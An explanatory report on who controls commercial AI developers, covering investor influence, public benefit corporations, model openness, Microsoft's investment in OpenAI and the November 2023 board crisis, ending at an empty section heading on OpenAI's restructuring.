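# Who controls commercial AI developers: large investors, stated missions and closed models

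## How investors gain control over an AI developer, and what makes a model closed

Commercial AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell the use of them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google has its own developer, Google DeepMind. To train a model, a developer uses specialized chips to process enormous amounts of text, images and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model for customers takes more of these chips. The cost of this computing power, which the industry calls "compute", has strongly influenced who owns and directs these companies.

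OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Both have since taken billions of dollars from much larger technology firms. Both also keep their leading models closed: they don't release the weights, and others can use the models only through products or paid connections that the developer controls. People who rely on a closed model therefore depend on whoever directs the company behind it. It can be hard to tell who that is, because the profits, votes, board seats and chips may each belong to different parties.

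### Why developers need outside money

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, and improvements in chip performance per dollar roughly account for the difference. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

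Sales now cover a good part of such bills, but a developer's revenue cannot cover what it has promised to spend in the future. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Mowshowitz also put its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. A data center that draws a gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build, so a developer has to commit the money well before it knows what its customers will want.

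Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, were the main early investors. The most detailed account of why is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer-protection agency. In 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents. The report cites public reports that Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, and that Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Google owned the chips, buildings, cooling and networks that the developers lacked. Some developers had been waiting months for servers. Each of the three cloud providers also designed its own AI chips, which as of January 2025 other companies could rent through its cloud but could not buy.

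The cloud companies had their own reasons to invest. Developers agreed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, an arrangement the FTC staff called circular spending. One provider noted in an internal document that if its developer ran out of money, the provider could resell the machines' capacity or use it itself. Another saw its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to build leading models. Based on the documents, several companies appear to have treated the investment and the cloud commitment as linked, and one listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal. Yet one of the companies had stated publicly that a separate team made the investment decision and that the cloud commitment was a different matter.

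By 2026 even the cloud companies were nearing the limit of what they could fund from their own cash. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest of them would spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year, and Epoch AI calculated that spending by the five biggest builders was about to overtake the cash their businesses bring in. Banks, insurers and private funds have started to fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. The lenders accepted some of the risk of an Anthropic default, but for most of the money they still wanted a guarantee from a supplier, either Google or the chip company Broadcom. Both firms profit when Anthropic installs more of Google's chips.

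### The routes of influence

An investor may influence a developer through an economic interest, voting control, the right to appoint directors, contractual control rights, access to technology, or the developer's dependence on the investor's compute. Deals combine these differently, and an investor may have a great deal of one and none of another.

An economic interest is a right to a share of a company's profits or of its value in a sale. The FTC staff found revenue-sharing terms in several partnerships, along with ownership stakes and rights to profits. Such an interest gives an investor a reason to care about a developer's decisions but doesn't by itself give the investor a way to change them. Amazon and Google, for example, own Anthropic stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them.

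Voting control is the power to decide shareholder votes, chiefly those to elect directors and approve mergers. It does not require an economic interest in the company. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the founders' company receives a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits.

Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve budgets and strategy, so the right to choose them often matters more than any other vote. A company can separate this right from ordinary voting and give it to one investor or to a body with no money at stake. An observer's seat gives less control, because its holder attends board meetings but can't vote. Microsoft had one at OpenAI until 2024, and after giving it up still received information from OpenAI and met with it regularly. Earlier,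 one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Contracts can give investors some control over decisions that management would otherwise make. The FTC staff found contracts that gave investors the right to be consulted and to receive advance notice of important decisions. They also found exclusive arrangements and "parity" terms, which require a developer to treat its investor's cloud as well as it treats its own sales channel. At least one parity term in practice prevented the developer from releasing a new model by itself before launching it on the investor's cloud, and from selling a substantially better version directly. The staff anonymized much of this evidence and cautioned that investors differed in how far they had used their rights. The evidence shows what the contracts allowed as of September 2024, but much less about how often anyone relied on them.

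Several agreements also gave cloud providers access to the developer's models, training methods or source code, in some cases with a right to test or sell the results. This access gives an investor indirect influence, because one that could keep working with the technology after a dispute has less to lose and can bargain harder. A model closed to the public may also be partly open to an investor who is building a competing model.

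A developer can depend on a company for computing power even if that company owns no shares in it and has no seat on its board. Software written for one company's chips may not run on another's, and other suppliers may have no spare capacity. Anthropic rents some of its computing power from xAI, a competing developer founded by Elon Musk and now owned by his rocket company SpaceX. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The investment-research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

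An invented case shows how these routes interact. Northgate, a cloud provider, owns 30% of Harbor, an AI developer, in non-voting stock and has no one on Harbor's board. Harbor's directors vote unanimously to launch a coding assistant that needs 40,000 chips. Harbor rents 25,000 chips from Northgate, but its existing products use all of them. Its contract lets Northgate refuse new orders, and Northgate does so. Other clouds quote a wait of nine months, and Harbor's engineers would need several more to rewrite their software for different chips. Competitors will have taken the customers by then, so Northgate's refusal leads Harbor to drop the product, even though Northgate has no vote.

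Northgate's 30% stake did not give it this power; it could have refused with no stake at all. The stake affects whether refusing is profitable. Suppose the assistant would add $10 billion to Harbor's value, of which Northgate's share is $3 billion, and would cost Northgate's own coding product $5 billion. Northgate would be $2 billion better off refusing, provided it could rent the chips to someone else. If it owned 60% of Harbor, its share of the gain would be $6 billion, which exceeds the $5 billion loss, and it would want to supply the chips. A larger economic interest can therefore make an investor less inclined to obstruct a developer, which is one reason the percentage an investor owns is a poor guide to how much trouble it might cause.

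### The legal forms

A company's legal form determines who chooses its directors and whose interests they must consider. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the board, and the board runs the business for the shareholders' financial benefit. xAI took this form after about a year as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, according to the conference slides *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026). Microsoft and Alphabet are also ordinary corporations, but they must also disclose their finances and risks to the stock market.

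A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must serve its mission, and state attorneys general, who supervise charities, can enforce that duty. But a nonprofit has no shares to sell. OpenAI dealt with this in 2019 by creating a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit and capping investors' returns at 100 times their money. A nonprofit parent can keep the power to appoint the subsidiary's board while outsiders supply the capital and take most of the profit.

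#### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is the company through which OpenAI has operated since October 2025. Both are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. It does not set how much weight each should get. A director's decision meets the duty to shareholders if it is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This standard protects a board whether it gives up profit for the mission or gives up some of the mission for profit.

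Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. At a company worth $500 billion, shareholders would need $10 billion of stock to sue before a listing but only $2 million afterward, so many more investors could sue. In an ordinary corporation, a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf doesn't need to hold a minimum amount of stock, according to the free legal textbook platform Open Casebook.

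Users and the general public cannot bring this kind of suit, however badly a board strikes the balance. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but this does not give anyone a legal claim. People can still sue over their own injuries under other laws. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the plaintiffs allege that features of an OpenAI model fostered psychological dependency. Such a case depends on the product's design, and a court could decide it without considering whether the directors had neglected the mission.

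A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication. Its directors also face little personal financial risk from losing a lawsuit. Delaware companies can exempt directors from paying damages for many failings, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Failing to balance interests as the law requires counts as neither, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. In practice, a PBC's mission depends mostly on who sits on its board, so the next two devices are important.

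#### Purpose trusts and multi-class stock

A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim rather than for named people, as an ordinary trust does. If the property is stock with the right to elect directors, the trustees can choose board members who don't owe their seats to investors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they generally elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of stock. The protection such a trust gives depends on who can amend or dissolve it, and on what terms.

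Multi-class stock divides a company's shares into groups with different rights. Anthropic's Class A shares, the only ones on sale to the public, carry one vote each. Its Class N shares have the same claim on profits but no general vote. The founders' single share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so they could outvote a buyer who acquired every Class A share. Multi-class stock is also common outside AI. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

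Large investors have opposed dual-class stock for years because it leaves shareholders with no way to remove managers who perform badly. Founders can cite Ritter's figures in reply. Technology companies that have listed with two classes of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because founders are best able to insist on keeping control when their companies are unusually promising.

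A developer can combine corporate forms. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent above a public benefit corporation (PBC), and Anthropic is a PBC with a purpose trust and five classes of stock. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that a corporate form gives certain people discretion without specifying how they should use it. For example, a trustee who elects directors to serve the mission still has to decide what the mission requires.

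### Degrees of openness

The FTC staff describe openness as a spectrum, on which a developer may publish the weights, the training code, the training data or a description of it, and may allow or forbid various uses. Each of these choices affects what an outsider can find out, such as whether a model gives men and women different medical advice for the same symptoms.

With a hosted product such as a chatbot, a researcher can type questions and compare the answers. A few dozen comparisons might reveal a large difference. But the product adds hidden instructions, filters and sometimes a memory of past conversations, and the researcher cannot separate their effects from the model's. The developer may also change any of them overnight, so earlier results may no longer hold.

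Paid access through an application programming interface (API) lets the researcher's own software send questions to the developer's servers. This makes it practical to test thousands of matched pairs, usually on a named version of the model with fewer layers around it. The researcher can measure how often the advice differs and by how much, but cannot see why, because the API returns little besides answers. The researcher also has to trust that the server is running the named version, and the developer can retire that version or close the account. The API does not give access to models that the company uses only internally.

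Downloadable weights remove that dependence. The researcher can keep a fixed copy, repeat the test years later, and let others check it on the same copy. The researcher can also examine the calculations inside the model as it answers, alter them, and retrain the model to see whether the difference disappears. Another researcher might remove the safety training to learn what someone could do with the model if they wanted to misuse it. The weights do not show where the difference came from, and no one can reliably tell from the weights alone whether a model saw the questions of a public test during its training. The largest models also need more hardware than most universities have, and a license may restrict what people do with a model they have downloaded.

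If the developer also publishes the training data and code, the researcher can search the data for medical texts that treat the sexes differently, remove them, and retrain the model. This is feasible for a small model, but almost nobody can afford to retrain a leading one, though searching its data would still be useful. Even complete publication covers only the model, not what the company's directors discussed or what they promised an investor.

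A model's degree of openness determines how much a new owner can change for the people who already use it. A new owner of a closed model can alter it, raise its price or withdraw it for all users at once. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, though a new owner can decline to publish the next model. People who fear a developer's power see this permanence as an advantage, while those who fear misuse see it as a danger.

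### The leading developers in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three companies keep them closed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the two headline entries in a November 2026 trial on real research tasks, described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Google's models are the Gemini family. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

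Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimated that OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in computing power at the end of 2025, though the figures were too uncertain to be sure. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division was probably fifth, and Meta's position was unclear. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and the SpaceX division each belong to a parent company that runs its own data centers, so one owner controls the votes, the board and the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent and rent much of their compute from companies that sell competing models.

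## Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, from 2019 to the board crisis of 2023

In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. They believed that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to a January 2026 court ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). AGI is roughly AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors including Musk and Amazon's cloud division pledged $1 billion.

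OpenAI's founding documents committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", which leaves room for exceptions. The original announcement also said the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015) posted a copy with that wording the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely", although the word would have supported OpenAI's later use of safety as a reason for withholding its models.

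The court ruling comes from a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit and Microsoft of helping it. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found he had sued too late. The case made many contracts, emails and text messages public, and the technology news site GeekWire went through more than 200 of them. These documents are the best evidence of what Microsoft bought and how it used it, though Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support his claims.

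### The capped-profit company

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing power they needed. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while the others leaned toward a for-profit affiliate. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI announced the affiliate in March 2019.

OpenAI (2019) called its new partnership, OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit remained the parent, and its board controlled the partnership. The nonprofit moved its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the partnership. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a right to some of the profits but no vote on who ran the business. They all signed agreements that the mission came first, even if this cost them their entire stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not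 vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to negotiate lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above an investor's cap would go to the nonprofit.

In a simplified example, a first-round investor puts in $10 million and is entitled to 1% of the partnership's total payouts, up to the cap. If the partnership pays out $30 billion, the investor receives $300 million and the cap has no effect. At $100 billion, the investor has received $1 billion, which is the cap of 100 times the original investment, and gets nothing more. If payouts reach $150 billion, the nonprofit collects the $500 million that would otherwise go to the investor. In a talk on the website of STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship program, a speaker from OpenAI compared the stake to a bond because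 the company's obligation to the investor is finite.

TechCrunch used the same $10 million stake to show why the arrangement worried some people. Very few investments return a hundredfold, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Before Microsoft invested, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she doubted it was very constraining or very altruistic. An OpenAI witness later said that more than $250 billion had to be paid out under the caps before the nonprofit received the excess.

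The nonprofit did have a small entitlement of its own. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, analyzed the terms as they stood in 2023. According to his analysis, reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion to satisfy everyone's capped claims. The nonprofit's share was $6.08 billion, or about 2.2%, based on a $60.8 million valuation of the intellectual property it had contributed. The nonprofit therefore controlled the company but would receive very little of its money unless OpenAI became enormously profitable.

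### What Microsoft bought

In 2017 Microsoft's cloud executives refused to supply computing power for an OpenAI project on the video game Dota 2 because they expected to lose too much money. Two years later Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared its systems for training AI with Google's and "got very, very worried". Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, still wanted the company to build its own models. Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than the alternatives, and they prevailed. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, observed that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing than from the capped return on its investment.

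Over the next four years Microsoft made three large investments. The court ruling lists the amounts and the return limits, which can be used to calculate the multiples.

| Date | Investment | Limit on Microsoft's return | Multiple | What else Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | Exclusive supply of cloud computing, and a one-year exclusive license to commercialize one model |
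| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | Broader rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first | Further intellectual property rights |

The three limits add up to $92 billion, the figure that Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) found in Microsoft's planning documents. The multiples fell over time, as OpenAI had said they would. But a limit that grows by 20% a year doubles in less than four years, so the lower multiples would have made little difference to an investor that could wait. According to Schizer, these increases would also have reduced the excess meant for the nonprofit. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken a real risk and could just as easily have received nothing.

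The contracts gave Microsoft stronger rights than the first announcements suggested. In July 2019, Microsoft (2019) and OpenAI (2019) described Microsoft as the "preferred partner" for commercializing OpenAI's technology. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any of it, and would refuse if a license went against the mission. But the agreement the companies signed that month required OpenAI to license one model exclusively to Microsoft for a year and not to open-source it during that time.

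By January 2023, the public description of the partnership was closer to the contract. Microsoft (2023) announced that it would use OpenAI's models throughout its products, sell access to them through Azure, its cloud service, and remain the exclusive cloud provider for all OpenAI's research and products. OpenAI (2023) emphasized that the nonprofit still governed the company.

Microsoft had no seat on that nonprofit's board and no vote for its directors, but it could veto some of the largest decisions. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, mergers and dissolution needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had put in 85% of the money, so none of these could happen without its consent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that its share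 later reached 98%. He also told the court that Microsoft had never refused a request, GeekWire reported. The nonprofit's board still chose the chief executive.

The board could also end Microsoft's access to new OpenAI models by declaring that the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licenses covered only technology short of AGI, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's directors would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That definition leaves a lot to judgment. Directors could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a model that did most office work but no manual work met it. Microsoft therefore had good reason to care who the directors were.

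At trial, Musk's lawyer argued that the 2023 agreement had already expanded Microsoft's access to include AGI. This conflicts with OpenAI's public description later that year and with GeekWire's account of the contracts, in which AGI remained excluded from Microsoft's access until the companies renegotiated in 2025. Further changes in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress. The software developer Simon Willison interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause.

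Microsoft came to depend on OpenAI as well. Nadella testified that the company could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for its own researchers, so its own researchers did not get one. GeekWire reported that he described Microsoft as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and said this was why he had insisted on access to the technology. In an April 2022 email, he worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM, which had given Microsoft its start in personal computers and then lost the lead to it.

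### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

While Microsoft was investing, OpenAI published less and less about its leading models. In February 2019 it published a paper describing GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

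In 2020, OpenAI still published a detailed paper on GPT-3, which gave the model's size (175 billion weights), its design and the mix of text in its training data. But OpenAI never released the weights. It sold access through an API from June, and in September it licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft. Other customers could keep using the API, but only Microsoft could work with the model itself. Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

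OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months after Microsoft's $10 billion investment. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains test results and a discussion of risks, but no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and safety. Sutskever, by then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

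OpenAI became more closed as Microsoft invested more, but its leaders had expected to become less open well before Microsoft's first investment. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to share less of the science as AI advanced, and Musk agreed. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. GPT-2 also fits badly with the idea that Microsoft's money caused OpenAI to close its models, since OpenAI withheld the full model five months before Microsoft's first investment and released it about four months after.

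The only direct evidence of Microsoft's influence is the 2019 contract, which barred OpenAI for one year from open-sourcing the model it licensed. The ruling doesn't name that model. If it was GPT-3, as the timing suggests, the ban would have ended around 2021, and OpenAI still did not publish the weights. The contract can therefore explain why one model stayed closed for about a year.

The need for revenue explains more of OpenAI's move to closed models, because giving a model away would undercut sales of access to it. In March 2019 OpenAI said it would focus on developing new technology and "not commercial products". When it launched its API the following year, it gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the models: the income would pay for research, few others could afford to run such large models, and OpenAI could cut off people who misused them.

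Microsoft added to the pressure on OpenAI to make money. During the negotiations in 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022 OpenAI had a revenue target of $100 million. Mira Murati, then a vice president, testified that Altman had told her they needed to reach it to receive Microsoft's next investment. After ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it, and advised that sooner was best.

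Google, by comparison, paid for its AI research out of its own profits. In 2022 it published the size and design of its language model PaLM. In May 2023, when ChatGPT had become a serious competitor, it withheld both for the successor, PaLM 2. Competition was evidently enough to make a developer secretive without pressure from an outside investor. OpenAI might well have kept GPT-4 closed whoever had funded it, provided it still had to earn the money back. Microsoft's investment made this financially worthwhile, and for a time OpenAI was under contract to keep one model closed, but the evidence does not show that Microsoft demanded the secrecy around GPT-4.

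OpenAI still released the weights of some models. In September 2022 it published the weights of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, and in August 2025 it released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI both times. None of these models was OpenAI's most capable, so it lost few sales by releasing them.

### The board's case against Altman

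In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. A majority of four could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive without investors' approval. On paper, the board was in a strong position to protect the mission. Investors did not choose its members, and both investors and employees had accepted in writing that they might lose their entire financial stake for the sake of the mission.

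The directors knew much less than this power required. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's existence from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that OpenAI could make a major release without the board's knowledge, while Toner testified that she was used to the board not knowing much. Altman answered that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months and that he had considered this release a research preview of existing technology.

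When the board dismissed Altman, its only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Testimony in 2026 pointed to a long dispute about his honesty, rather than the alarming technical breakthrough that many supposed the directors had seen. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner told the court that no single event had caused the dismissal, and Fortune (2026) quoted her as citing Altman's "resistance of board oversight" as well as his lack of candor.

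The dispute was also about safety. Murati, who had become chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Murati did not believe he was telling the truth. If the directors could not trust what Altman told them about safety reviews, they could hardly judge whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission. Altman disputed the accusations and blamed misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said in court (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

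### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the four other directors told Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her as interim chief executive. On Friday she called Nadella and Scott to warn them, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". At noon San Francisco time, the board announced the dismissal and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, as did the head of research and several other researchers. Woo, Gardizy and colleagues report in *Interim OpenAI CEO* that Murati told the staff that afternoon that the relationship with Microsoft was stable. By then many employees were telling Altman and Brockman that they would leave as well.

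Early on Saturday, Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft put the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the OpenAI shares they stood to lose. Sutskever, who spent most of the weekend off the internet, testified that he hadn't known about this plan at first.

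After the dismissal, the directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever was "not excited" about the idea, and the merger did not happen. Microsoft could probably have blocked it anyway, because its approval rights covered mergers.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. He later testified that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been OpenAI's people going to a competitor.

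On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, and the letter mentioned Microsoft's assurance that it had jobs for all of them. The employees also complained that the board had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". This was a correct reading of OpenAI's founding agreements, which the employees had all signed. Sutskever also signed the letter. He told the court he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

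The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital to buy shares from its staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead at that price if the company collapsed. Microsoft's offer also meant that employees could leave without giving up their pay or the value of their shares. These financial incentives make it hard to know how many of those who signed thought the board was wrong about Altman.

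Toner testified that Microsoft's job offer "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the mission, because it made the threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Scott's emails show that employees were promising to resign before Microsoft offered anyone a job, so the offer did not start the revolt. But without it, hundreds of people would have had to find new employers or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company. The directors might then have held out longer, and some employees might have changed their minds about leaving.

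### Who chose the new board

On Tuesday, November 21, Altman negotiated his return and discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The next day, Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that the result suited Microsoft. The messages, which became public only through Musk's lawsuit, show how much Microsoft had tried to influence it.

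During the trial, GeekWire described an unredacted version that includes the names. Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. William "Bing" Gordon, a former Amazon director whom Scott had suggested, dropped out of consideration after Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. His own suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board the following year. Asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, he said he didn't think safety had been the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up".

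Musk's lawyers called this control of a charity by a for-profit company. Nadella replied that Altman had asked for his opinion and that the board had been free to ignore it. The appointment of Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, partly supports Nadella. Smith considered Summers "too risky", but Altman was willing to accept him, and Summers got the seat. He joined D'Angelo, the only director to stay on, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair. Taylor later testified that the old directors formally appointed the new ones. Microsoft could not dictate the new board, but it had a say in who would oversee the mission, although OpenAI's agreements had given it no such role.

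OpenAI announced the agreement that Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board, and Microsoft soon received the observer's seat that it held until 2024. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board but nothing that required his removal. The company did not publish the full report, and Altman rejoined the board.

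The old board had used its legal power as the agreements allowed, but within five days it had lost the support it needed to run the company. The episode still alarmed investors. Fortune (2025) reported that they told Altman they never again wanted a nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk. Altman's own reasons for wanting a change predated the crisis. In February 2022, he had shared with Microsoft plans to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

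## OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation

After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI still had to raise very large sums from investors who had watched a nonprofit board dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, without consulting them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business and receive billions of dollars in shares. Later that year, OpenAI argued that it "must" change its structure to raise enough capital, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded. Fortune reported that OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft also limited its ability to raise money.

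Under this first plan, the business would have become a PBC that the nonprofit no longer oversaw. The nonprofit would have turned to charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers at the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, doubted that a nonprofit doing this work would still have the same mission. The plan would also have taken away the nonprofit's control over a leading AI developer, which was arguably its most valuable asset.

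OpenAI had to deal with the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

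In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In early May OpenAI gave up the central part of its plan, announcing that the business would still become a PBC but the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings had an obvious interest in taking the credit, but OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also said the company had made several changes as a result of talks with them. The petitioners' contribution is harder to judge because OpenAI's later reply, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), accused them of "serious misconceptions".

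### Who received what

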